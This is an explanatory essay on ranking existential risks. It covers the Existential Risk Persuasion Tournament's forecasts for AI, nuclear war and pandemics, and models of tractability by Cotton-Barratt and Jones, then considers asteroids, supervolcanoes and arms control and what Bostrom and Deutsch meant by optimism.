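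Questioning can change an expert's answer considerably. Beard and colleagues describe interviews in which David Manheim, a risk researcher, asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that would kill a billion people. Many denied that it could happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason it was impossible, then had them think through what properties such a disease would need. After that, only one still called it impossible, citing confidence in public health services.

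Another approach is to find people who predict well. The Good Judgment Project asked more than 2,000 volunteers to forecast world events and identified "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. In some tests they did better than specialists and intelligence professionals, but their advantage shrank considerably for events more than a year away.

Researchers can estimate the risks from climate change, pandemics and asteroids by combining historical data with scientific models. For AI, they can either fill in causal models with guesses or have groups of people debate those guesses. Beard and colleagues recommend replacing the usual surveys of AI experts with a more structured method.

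### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A major attempt to estimate the probability of existential risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers combined these into mixed teams, whose members tried to persuade one another and wrote a shared summary of the arguments. In the last stage, participants read another team's summary and made their final forecasts.

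Paying people for accuracy about 2100 is impractical, and nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers rewarded accuracy on short-range questions and gave prizes for persuasive explanations. For questions about years after 2030, they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted the other experts' and superforecasters' answers and earned more if those predictions were right.

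The next table shows each group's median forecast for 2100. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts in the field | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
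| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The organisers asked about the total separately, so the rows do not add up to it. They also kept the pathogen questions out of the team discussions because they feared participants would come up with dangerous ideas. Instead, they put those questions in surveys before and after the tournament. Only seven biology experts answered the final survey, while 13 nuclear experts and about 30 AI experts answered the questions in their own fields.

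Each row of the expert columns shows specialists judging their own field, so the rows reflect different people's views. Williams writes that every group considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but the biology experts' median for engineered pathogens was 1%, higher than the nuclear experts' median of 0.55% for nuclear weapons. One group had only seven people and the other 13, so neither order is reliable.

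Superforecasters gave far lower estimates than Ord, even allowing for his broader definition of catastrophe and his later end date of 2120. They also ranked nuclear weapons above engineered pathogens, with more than seven times the extinction risk, whereas Ord considers engineered pandemics more than 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Both put AI first, but it is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war on Ord's figures and about five times as dangerous on the superforecasters'.

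### Nuclear weapons first, or AI

Superforecasters give nuclear weapons the highest probability of causing a catastrophe (4%, compared with 2.13% for AI), but they give AI the highest probability of causing extinction (0.38%, compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons). The experts give AI the highest probability of causing either.

The two orders are consistent. Dividing the median extinction estimate by the median catastrophe estimate gives a rough idea of how often each kind of catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. The result is about one in six for AI and one in 54 for nuclear weapons. Participants pointed out that a nuclear war would probably spare much of the Southern Hemisphere and remote places such as Pacific islands. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that AI may have ranked higher for extinction because it could hunt down survivors.

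A single list of "the greatest risks" therefore needs a stated threshold. Ranking by expected deaths also requires an assumption about how many people a catastrophe short of extinction would kill, which the tournament's questions did not cover. If such catastrophes killed exactly 10% of 8 billion people, the superforecasters' medians would imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI and 37 million from nuclear weapons. If they killed 30%, the same probabilities would imply about 72 million from AI and 100 million from nuclear weapons, reversing the order.

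Participants' order changed again when they were asked how to allocate resources. Both groups gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, superforecasters in the post-tournament survey gave the most to nuclear weapons and the second most to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar suggest that superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at present, making it the higher marginal priority, but thought nuclear risk should receive more overall, making it the higher absolute priority.

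### Why views did not converge

The organisers had hoped that the estimates of experts and of generalists with good judgement would move closer together. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In the separate surveys on engineered pathogens, the groups moved further apart, as superforecasters lowered their estimate of extinction risk by about a factor of ten and experts raised theirs slightly, although half of the 14 biology experts had dropped out by then.

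Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully and updating on it, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought and felt freer to do so when nobody could soon prove them wrong. In support, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and that they overestimated how worried others were.

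Participants also blamed the format. In the comments on the announcement, some describe slow written exchanges with anonymous teammates, and one often waited more than a week for a reply. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, recalls that attempts to persuade were spread over 59 questions, when he wanted to concentrate on a few central disagreements. He met no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, and many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype. These complaints suggest that a better tournament might have changed people's views more, although when the organisers contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most had kept their original views.

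Before the two groups met, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk from AI is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts were also more likely to drop out (51% against 19%). One commenter argued that the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. If so, their median estimate may not represent experts in general.

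Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, participants imagined that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts, so the experts' median was still six times as high.

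When probabilities are very low, the wording of a question can affect the answer more than the respondent's beliefs do. In a survey of the public run alongside the tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible, but did not know of a test on them. An effect a thousandth as strong could still change their answers by a factor of 1,000.

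### How the short-range forecasts fared

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result. The first three rows are tests of language models in mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

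| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were more than 30 times the actual amount.

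Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than college-educated members of the public. But individual participants were no more accurate than a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but not the trend formula. This is a reason to prefer a group's median to one famous person's estimate, at least for questions about the next few years.

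### Whether short-range skill carries over

There is only weak evidence for giving the superforecasters' low estimates extra weight because of their record, as people often do. Rowe and Beard saw no clear reason to assume that accuracy over months is even positively correlated with accuracy over a century. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

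In the results so far, tournament participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about any of the long-term risks. The most accurate people were about as worried as the rest, so we can't use their record to determine whose long-term estimates are right.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, provides only weak evidence for the lower estimates of AI risk. Among the best scorers, the median risk of extinction from AI was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, well below the figures for their groups as a whole. But the figure for AI experts comes from just five people. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together, so their scores may partly reflect how well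 they know one another.

Waiting until 2100 would not help much either. If humanity survives the century, a forecaster who gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction will have assigned 99.62% to what happened, and one who said 3% will have assigned 97%, so survival would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.03. Better evidence might come from earlier developments about which the two camps make clearly different predictions, such as how AI systems behave once they become more capable. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions about such developments with people whose estimates of the AI risk ranged from about 0.12% to 20%.

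More recent forecasts cover narrower outcomes over shorter periods, and experts and forecasters do not always disagree. For *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The experts put it at 5%, well above the superforecasters' estimate, according to Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in biology or biosecurity put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. The best generalist forecasters gave similar answers. A fivefold rise could move engineered pandemics up a ranking of risks, but most epidemics would kill far less than a tenth of humanity.

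The missed forecasts about AI undermine one reason for thinking it a distant danger, though they do not show that it will cause a disaster. They could also change the ranking, because superforecasters would only have to double their estimate of catastrophe from AI for it to overtake nuclear weapons. Between the summers of 2022 and 2023, the estimate on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, rose from 6% to 15%. Astral Codex Ten calculates that the same proportional increase would raise the superforecasters' figure to about 5%, which would put AI first for catastrophe as well as extinction.

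## Tractability, or how much extra effort would achieve

Even if forecasters agreed on how likely each catastrophe was, a donor would still need to know how far extra work could lower those probabilities. For some goals this is easy to estimate. A government that wants to give every child a laptop can work out the cost fairly well, because it would be repeating a known task many times. Nobody can do the same for finding a way to keep very advanced AI under human control. That only has to be done once, and people may not know how much work it will take even to within a factor of ten.

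### A hidden threshold of effort

Cotton-Barratt proposes a simple model for problems of this kind. Each problem is solved completely once total effort reaches a threshold, and any less effort achieves nothing. Real progress is rarely so abrupt, but because nobody knows the threshold in advance, the chance of success rises smoothly as people do more work.

The model also needs an assumption about where the threshold might be. Someone who has little idea how hard a problem is may think that solving it is about as likely to take between one and ten times the effort so far as between ten and 100 times. They treat each order of magnitude as equally likely, up to some limit.

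Let z be the effort so far, y the upper limit, and p the chance of success by the time total effort reaches y. The remaining probability, 1 − p, covers the possibilities that the problem is impossible or takes more effort than y. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches R is then

p × ln(R/z) ÷ ln(y/z),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is zero when R equals z and rises to p when R equals y. Every doubling of effort adds the same amount. If p is 50% and y is 100 times z, each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points, so the step from $1 million to $2 million is worth as much as the step from $10 million to $20 million.

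To find what one more dollar achieves now, take the slope of this curve at z:

[p ÷ ln(y/z)] × (1/z).

The second factor is neglectedness, so the first is tractability. Multiplying the expression by the benefit of a solution gives the framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt did not set out to reproduce that framework, and he takes the match as some evidence that it is sound.

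| Chance of success (p) | Upper limit ÷ effort so far (y/z) | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 0.054 |
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 0.036 |
| 5% | 100 | 0.011 |

A tractability of 0.11 means that 1% more effort has about a 0.11% chance of solving the problem. Raising the upper limit on the problem's difficulty a hundredfold only halves this figure, but making success a tenth as likely divides it by ten. Doubt about whether a problem can be solved at all therefore matters much more than doubt about how hard it is.

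Cotton-Barratt applies the model to nuclear fusion. He supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that a working technology would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. Each dollar then has an expected benefit of about $22. The benefit would be $11 if total spending had to grow 10,000-fold to reach the same 50% chance, and $2 if the chance of success after hundredfold growth were 5%.

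However, p has to be estimated for a particular y. Suppose someone gives a problem a 50% chance of being solved by the time effort has grown 10,000-fold, but the world will never increase its effort more than a hundredfold. They could just as well say that p is 25% and y/z is 100, since both pairs give a tractability of 0.054. A problem that needs more effort than people will ever make is, for practical purposes, impossible to solve.

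The model also fails when a solution is clearly far away. Cotton-Barratt's example is sending people to other stars, which may be possible, but nobody could do it soon, however much money they had. In such cases, the next doubling of effort achieves much less than the formula predicts.

### When an attempt fails

In this model, a problem can look more tractable after a failure. Suppose p starts at 50% and y/z at 100, and ten times the original effort brings no success. That rules out half the range up to y. The chance of eventual success falls from one half to one third, but reaching y now takes only ten times the effort so far, so tractability rises from 0.11 to 0.14. The next dollar still achieves less than before, because the problem is only a tenth as neglected.

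This result depends on y staying the same. If failure persuades people that the solution could still take 100 times the effort made so far, tractability falls to 0.07. They have to decide how far a failure is evidence about the problem rather than just the method they tried.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies this choice in an economic model. A researcher can invent new approaches at a cost, each either valid or flawed. A flawed approach never works, while a valid one works quickly if the problem is easy and slowly if it is hard. The researcher observes only whether an approach has succeeded.

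For example, suppose there is an even chance that the problem is easy and an even chance that each approach is valid. A year of work on a valid approach succeeds 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. After one failed year, the chance that the approach is valid falls from 50% to 35%, and the chance that the problem is easy falls from 50% to 39%. The chance that a year of work on an untried approach would succeed also falls, from 22.5% to 18.5%.

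Wu finds that a researcher who doesn't know how hard a problem is does best by alternating between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. If the researcher knew the difficulty, returning to an abandoned approach would never make sense. A long record of failure with one method is therefore some reason for pessimism about a risk, but a weaker one than failure with many different methods.

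### How much of a risk money can remove

Extra work may reduce a risk without eliminating it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) distinguishes between the share of the risk that spending could ever remove and how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In his central example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over about a decade. Unlimited spending could lower that risk only to 0.5%, and each year's worth of gross domestic product (GDP) spent would remove half of the removable risk that remained. The risk would fall to 0.75% after one year's GDP and to 0.625% after two.

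On these figures, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even counting only people alive today. If spending could remove only a quarter of the risk instead of half, the best amount would fall to about 8%, as it would if the original risk were half as large. If spending could remove only a tenth, the best amount would be zero.

In Jones's model, the value of the first dollar depends as much on difficulty as on the share of the risk that money can remove. Cutting the effectiveness of spending to a tenth would also make it best to spend nothing. Difficulty matters this much because each additional dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk, whereas in Cotton-Barratt's model each doubling of effort adds the same chance of success. A donor can treat difficulty as secondary only if they are uncertain about it over several orders of magnitude. If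 they have good evidence that a method is expensive, they should lower their estimate of what it would achieve to fully reflect that.

### Logarithmic returns

Most existential risks involve many separate problems. Work on pandemics, for example, includes vaccines, air filters and laboratory security. In *Part 4* of a series on setting research priorities, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that returns to work in such a field are also roughly logarithmic.

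A field might have ten problems that take about one unit of work each, ten that take about 10 units, and ten that take about 100. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten take about 10 units in total, the next ten take 100, and the last ten take 1,000. If hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones on average, every tenfold increase in effort brings roughly the same benefit.

Cotton-Barratt finds that the pattern roughly holds even if researchers cannot tell which problems are easy and divide their effort equally among them. The pattern is less accurate when a field's problems are nearly all solved. In one of his examples, with 100 problems that are each 5% harder than the last, doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units divides the value of the next unit by 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would divide it by 2.

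Some evidence from real research supports this pattern. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has stayed roughly level, although spending on drug research has grown exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found that major scientific discoveries also arrive at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* describes research by Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the rate of progress in computer chips, crop yields and healthcare also takes ever more effort.

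These studies measure discoveries and technical progress, which may not reduce a risk in the same proportion. The theory is not independent evidence, because it assumes from the start that the difficulty of problems varies over many orders of magnitude. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* uses a similar model of research and warns that the model largely "assumes the conclusion".

Young fields may also behave differently. One study that Cotton-Barratt cites compared the number of leading contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. It found that the number of leading contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones. With square-root returns, each doubling of effort adds more than the one before. If research on a neglected risk behaves like this, it may be more tractable than the logarithmic rule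 implies.

### How widely tractability varies

If returns are logarithmic, most problems worth considering arguably lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. Suppose that doubling the effort on a typical problem solves 10% of it, or gives a 10% chance of solving it. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times as tractable, and such opportunities are rare. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, for the same 10% progress. Humanity could probably do better than that on most problems it can solve at all.

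Risks vary much more in importance than in tractability. Ord thinks AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. If the world spent the same amount on each, extra work on nuclear war would have to be 100 times as tractable to do as much good. Nuclear war would then have to be at the very top of the range of tractability and AI at the very bottom.

Proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, used to be an example of a very hard problem on which a thousand times the resources would probably bring much better than a 10% chance of success. Mathematicians now have a 17-million-line proof, released in November 2026, which the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies as correct. The proof shows that experts can fail to solve a problem for more than a century even though it is solvable,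 but one famous success is little evidence about how tractability varies across problems.

The argument has several exceptions. Some problems may be impossible to solve, in which case p can be as low as the evidence warrants. Others may be solvable, but nobody knows how to approach them. The mathematician Richard Hamming recalled that nobody he worked with at Bell Labs studied time travel, teleportation or antigravity, even though the rewards would have been great, because they had no way to begin.

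Returns can also differ sharply from the logarithmic pattern. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Doubling the budget from $1 million to $2 million could not have vaccinated billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have made a large difference. When people clear a pile of rubbish, each extra worker removes about the same amount until none is left. In both cases, the effect of the next doubling depends on how much people have already spent.

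Attempts to influence the far future are perhaps the most serious exception. A charity that distributes medicine can count how many patients recover and drop methods that don't work. People who try to change human culture over thousands of years get almost no such feedback. One critic of the hundredfold range suggests that the tractability of these projects could vary by a factor of a million or more, and that many have less than a one in a million chance of solving a tenth of the problem.

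The same critic adds that a problem may be neglected because experts have tried to solve it and given up. A risk that looks promising because it is neglected may then be much less tractable than average. A donor who assumes average tractability for every neglected risk will overrate the ones that experts abandoned for good reasons.

### Best guesses and deadlines

A reasonable best guess about how hard a problem is can greatly mislead a donor. Suppose solving a problem in time would prevent a catastrophe, the rest of the world will spend $10 billion on it, and a group of donors could add $1 billion. Their best guess is that a solution will cost $10.5 billion in total. If they treat this figure as certain, they will conclude that the problem will be solved in time only if they contribute.

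Now suppose they admit that the cost could be anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion, with their belief spread evenly over orders of magnitude. There is a 50% chance that the world's $10 billion will be enough without them. The chance that the cost lies between $10 billion and $11 billion is

ln(11/10) ÷ ln(100/1) = 2.1%.

The best guess therefore made their contribution look almost 50 times as valuable as it was. A best guess can also make a contribution look less valuable than it is. If their best guess had been $30 billion, they would have concluded that their $1 billion was useless, although under the wider belief it would still have a 2.1% chance of making the difference.

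A small chance of success can still justify spending the money, even though the donors will probably make no difference. If the catastrophe had a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people without a solution, a 2.1% chance of preventing it would avert about 1.7 million expected deaths, at roughly $600 each.

Estimating importance and tractability separately can lead to a similar mistake if a risk is hardest to reduce when it is most dangerous. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely. In one, a technology carries a 20% risk, and a safety programme would remove a thousandth of it. In the other, the technology carries a 0.2% risk, and the programme would remove half. Multiplying the average risk (10.1%) by the average share removed (about 25%) gives a reduction of about 2.5 percentage points. The true expected reduction is 0.06 points, about one fortieth as much.

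Timing also affects the value of the work. Cotton-Barratt points out that if one funder does not pay for research, someone else will often do it later. If the world spends $5 billion a year on a problem, an extra $1 billion brings the solution forward by about a fifth of a year. For a steady danger such as asteroids, that avoids a fifth of a year's risk. But if the solution has to arrive before a dangerous technology does, the extra money helps only if the solution would otherwise have come too late and now comes in time.

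AI may be a problem of this kind, and the effect of safety work in the time available is unclear. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how fast people should develop AI, and its central unknown is how much protection a month of safety research provides. The model adds up each month's danger into a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. Halving H would lower a 75% risk to 50%, but an 11% risk only to about 6%. Even if research always halved the hazard, its benefit would therefore depend on how dangerous AI was to begin with.

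### Asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics and nuclear weapons

Asteroid deflection has the clearest record of success. In 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The pair became the first object in the Solar System whose orbit humans had shifted, according to the European Space Agency (ESA) video *The Incredible Adventures of the Hera mission*. ESA's Hera spacecraft has since arrived to study the result. ESA's *Hera’s asteroid shows its crater face* reports that the impact turned one entire side of Dimorphos into a flattened crater.

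The test largely removes the doubt about whether people can deflect a small asteroid, but it is weaker evidence about asteroids large enough to cause extinction. One 10 kilometres wide would be about 60 times as wide as Dimorphos and have more than 200,000 times its mass, so the same push would change its speed by less than 1/200,000 as much. Astronomers have already found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and none is known to be on course to hit the Earth in the next century. This search has greatly reduced the estimated risk, which leaves less for further work to achieve.

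Nobody has prevented a volcanic eruption. Engineers have suggested cooling the magma under Yellowstone, but no one has tried it, and it could be impossible or dangerous. If the problem is to stop a supervolcano from erupting, p and tractability are both low. Surviving an eruption is a more promising goal. The main threat is that ash and gases would block sunlight and ruin harvests, and people could prepare by storing food or developing ways to grow it with little light. The same preparations would help after a large asteroid impact or a nuclear war, so a score for supervolcanoes alone would understate their value.

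Past efforts against pandemics have achieved a great deal. Vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox by 1980, and in 2020 scientists produced working Covid-19 vaccines within a year of sequencing the virus's genome. Even so, Jones reports that Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people and that reduced economic activity cost the United States nearly 4% of GDP. A vaccine that takes a year would do little against an engineered disease that spread faster and killed most of the people it infected. Better masks, cleaner indoor air and earlier detection would work against many diseases, including new ones.

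Preventing people from making such a disease is harder. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. Some research intended to prevent pandemics could start one through a laboratory accident, so tractability can be negative. Neither the unknown-difficulty model nor the hundredfold range allows for this.

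Nuclear arms control has achieved large reductions, but it is hard to say how much safer they made the world. The number of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today. Much of the fall followed the end of the Cold War, so treaties and campaigns were only partly responsible. The remaining weapons could still kill a large share of humanity, and having fewer of them does not necessarily make war less likely. Progress can also be undone. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy all their land-based medium-range missiles, but the treaty collapsed in 2019. The unknown-difficulty model fits arms control poorly because it assumes that people only have to solve a problem once.

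This evidence suggests that deflecting asteroids is the most tractable of the four and preventing supervolcanic eruptions is the least, with pandemics and nuclear weapons in between. But asteroids shouldn't necessarily rank first, because Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics is about 300 times his estimate for all natural risks together. At equal levels of spending, work on asteroids would have to be more than 300 times as tractable as work on pandemics to do as much good, which is implausible given how well past work on pandemics has gone.

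Nuclear war is a closer case, because its rank depends on which catastrophes the list counts. On Ord's figures for existential catastrophe, work on nuclear war would have to be about 30 times as tractable as work on engineered pandemics to come first, which seems unlikely given how much depends on rival governments. But if the list counts any catastrophe that kills billions, nuclear war is the more probable of the two, at 5% against 3%, and arms control would come first at equal spending even if it were only two thirds as tractable.

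### Tractability in *The Precipice*

Ord's rule is to divide resources among risks in proportion to the size of each. The critics who fault him for hardly estimating tractability trace this rule to a suggestion by Cotton-Barratt for cases where people know the benefits of solving several problems but not how difficult they are. Cotton-Barratt called the rule a conjecture and saw no easy way to analyse it.

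The rule that spending should be proportional to the size of a risk follows from logarithmic returns if every risk is equally tractable. With tractability k, the next dollar spent on a risk of size B that already receives R dollars does an amount of good proportional to B × k ÷ R. The best division of money makes this figure equal for all the risks, since otherwise moving a dollar from one to another would do more good. R must therefore be proportional to B × k, or simply to B if k is the same for every risk.

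Ord estimates the existential risk at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. If the two risks were equally tractable, AI would get about 77% of the money for them. If pandemics were four times as tractable, AI's share would fall to 45%. The shares would be equal if pandemics were three and a third times as tractable, which is a small difference compared with a hundredfold range.

The critics accept that Ord may have had good reasons for leaving tractability out. He may have found probabilities easier to estimate, or expected further study to produce tractability estimates that were similar for every risk or very imprecise. Those reasons are convincing for the natural risks at the bottom of his list, which are so improbable that even a hundredfold advantage in tractability could not bring them level with AI. They are much less convincing for AI and engineered pandemics, because even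 a rough estimate could change which ranks first.

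## How belief in solvability raises or lowers a risk's rank

Two people who are both optimistic about engineered pandemics can give a donor opposite advice. One expects vaccines and early detection to improve fast enough without extra money, and would spend the money on something else. The other thinks the danger is serious but believes better masks and cleaner indoor air would greatly reduce it, and wants more money for both.

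### Four beliefs called optimism

People use the word "optimism" for at least four beliefs, which affect a ranking in different ways.

| Belief | What it changes | Effect on priority |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe will be avoided by default | Probability, and so importance | Lowers it |
| Extra effort would make the catastrophe much less likely | Tractability | Raises it |
| My own contribution would help | The marginal value of that person's work or money | Raises it for that person |
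| Things generally turn out well | Nothing specific to the risk | None |

Someone can hold several of these beliefs at once, and one can raise a risk's rank while another lowers it. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, and a donor is considering a programme to prevent it. The table shows how many expected deaths the programme would avert.

| Risk without the programme | It removes a tenth of the risk | It removes half of the risk |
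|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 million | 400 million |
| 1% | 8 million | 40 million |

A donor who moves from the top left of the table to the bottom right has become more optimistic about both the danger and the programme, but their estimate of the programme's value has halved.

The meaning of "by default" depends on who is deciding. For a single donor, it includes everything that governments, companies and other donors will do. If each donor expects the others to pay for a solution, each will rank the problem low, and nobody will pay. A forecast that a risk will be solved by default is therefore useful only if the forecaster specifies whose work is assumed.

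A problem that some people can help solve may also be out of reach for others. Two presidents could agree to dismantle their nuclear weapons, but a chemistry student cannot. The student might still help develop a vaccine, though this would make little difference if an equally good chemist would otherwise take the job. A president and a student who agree on every probability may therefore have good reason to rank the risks differently.

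General optimism is the least informative of the four beliefs. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker says there is no reason anyone's temperament should affect what happens in the world. He distinguishes a sunny temperament from a reasoned expectation of progress. But even a reasoned expectation leaves the order of risks unchanged if it applies equally to all of them. For example, halving the probability of every catastrophe on a list doesn't reorder the list, although all of them may then rank lower against other causes, such as treating malaria.

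Reordering the risks requires evidence about a particular one, such as the past success of vaccines against natural diseases. General optimism may come from a tendency to expect better outcomes than the facts support, which psychologists call "optimism bias", rather than from evidence.

### Bostrom on warming, accidents and aliens

Bostrom's 2002 paper shows how easy it is to mix these beliefs. He lists 11 ways humanity could suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability, and puts runaway global warming last. He ends that entry by saying that "hopefully" people will have the technology to counteract warming before it becomes truly dangerous.

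As a forecast, the remark expresses a belief that warming will be solved by default, which supports ranking it low on a list ordered by probability. But the remark does not specify who will develop the technology. If the technology will exist only because someone pays for research into cooling the planet, warming is solvable with effort. That would be a reason to fund the research now, and it could move warming up a list ordered by marginal value.

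Bostrom's nanotechnology scenarios involve bacteria-sized robots that can copy themselves. He ranks their deliberate misuse first on his list and an accident with them only sixth, because engineers could prevent accidents in many ways. For example, they could make the robots depend on a rare raw material that does not exist in the wild. But he warns that people may not take these precautions. A solution lowers a risk's probability only as far as people are likely to use it. Nuclear technology could be used only in peaceful reactors, but governments also built large arsenals and kept them ready to launch.

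Asteroids show how the same belief can raise a risk's priority and later lower it. Bostrom thought humanity would have a good chance of diverting an asteroid with a nuclear-armed rocket if astronomers detected it in time. In 2002, they had catalogued only a small fraction of the potentially dangerous ones, so his belief that the problem was solvable was a reason to fund the search. Now that astronomers have found nearly all of the largest near-Earth asteroids, the same belief is a reason to expect the problem to be solved by default.

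He would leave hostile aliens to later generations because he thinks people can do nothing about them now. This view is pessimistic, but it also leads to a low priority. In the framework's terms, tractability is zero, so the marginal value is zero too.

Being unable to prevent a disaster doesn't make it safe to wait, though. If an unstoppable asteroid were due next year, trying to deflect it would be pointless, but nobody would be safe. Bostrom can call the delay safe because he also thinks humanity is very unlikely to meet aliens soon. By the time humanity met them, it might have spread so far through space that they would need a long time to conquer it.

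A distant danger may still need attention now if people can influence it only at an early stage. Bostrom gives the example of a race to colonise space that is won by those who spend all their resources on further expansion. The damage might take a very long time to appear, but the race could be impossible to stop once it had begun. He therefore thinks this kind of danger should weigh heavily in long-term planning, unlike an alien attack.

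### Deutsch's thesis that all problems are soluble

The physicist David Deutsch makes a much stronger claim about solvability. In a TEDGlobal talk, Deutsch (2005) argued that if the laws of physics allow something, only a lack of knowledge can prevent people from doing it. He proposed carving two statements in stone: "problems are inevitable" and "problems are soluble". In Horgan's interview *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch defines optimism as the view that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, and that reason and science can supply that knowledge.

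Deutsch's thesis about solvability is about what people could do, not whether they will survive. He points out that most species and civilisations that ever existed are gone. He thinks humanity's survival depends on whether it creates the knowledge it needs in time, and he objects to treating survival as a matter of probability. Someone could accept everything he says about solvability and still expect humanity to die out this century.

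The thesis applies equally to all risks, so it cannot rank them. If asteroids, engineered diseases and hostile AI are all soluble problems, their order depends on how soon each danger will arrive and how long the missing knowledge will take to create. In Cotton-Barratt's formula for tractability, p ÷ ln(y/z), accepting the thesis means that p can't be low because no solution exists. But p can still be low because a solution would take more effort than people will ever make.

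The thesis is still a reason to prefer some kinds of work to others. Deutsch argues that no precaution can prevent a problem that nobody foresees, so people need the ability to fix things after they go wrong. On climate change, he told Horgan that geoengineering should come first, protecting people from the effects of the climate second, and cutting carbon dioxide emissions third. His examples of geoengineering in 2005 included swarms of mirrors in space to deflect sunlight. The same reasoning supports spending on general scientific ability, which would also help with unforeseen dangers.

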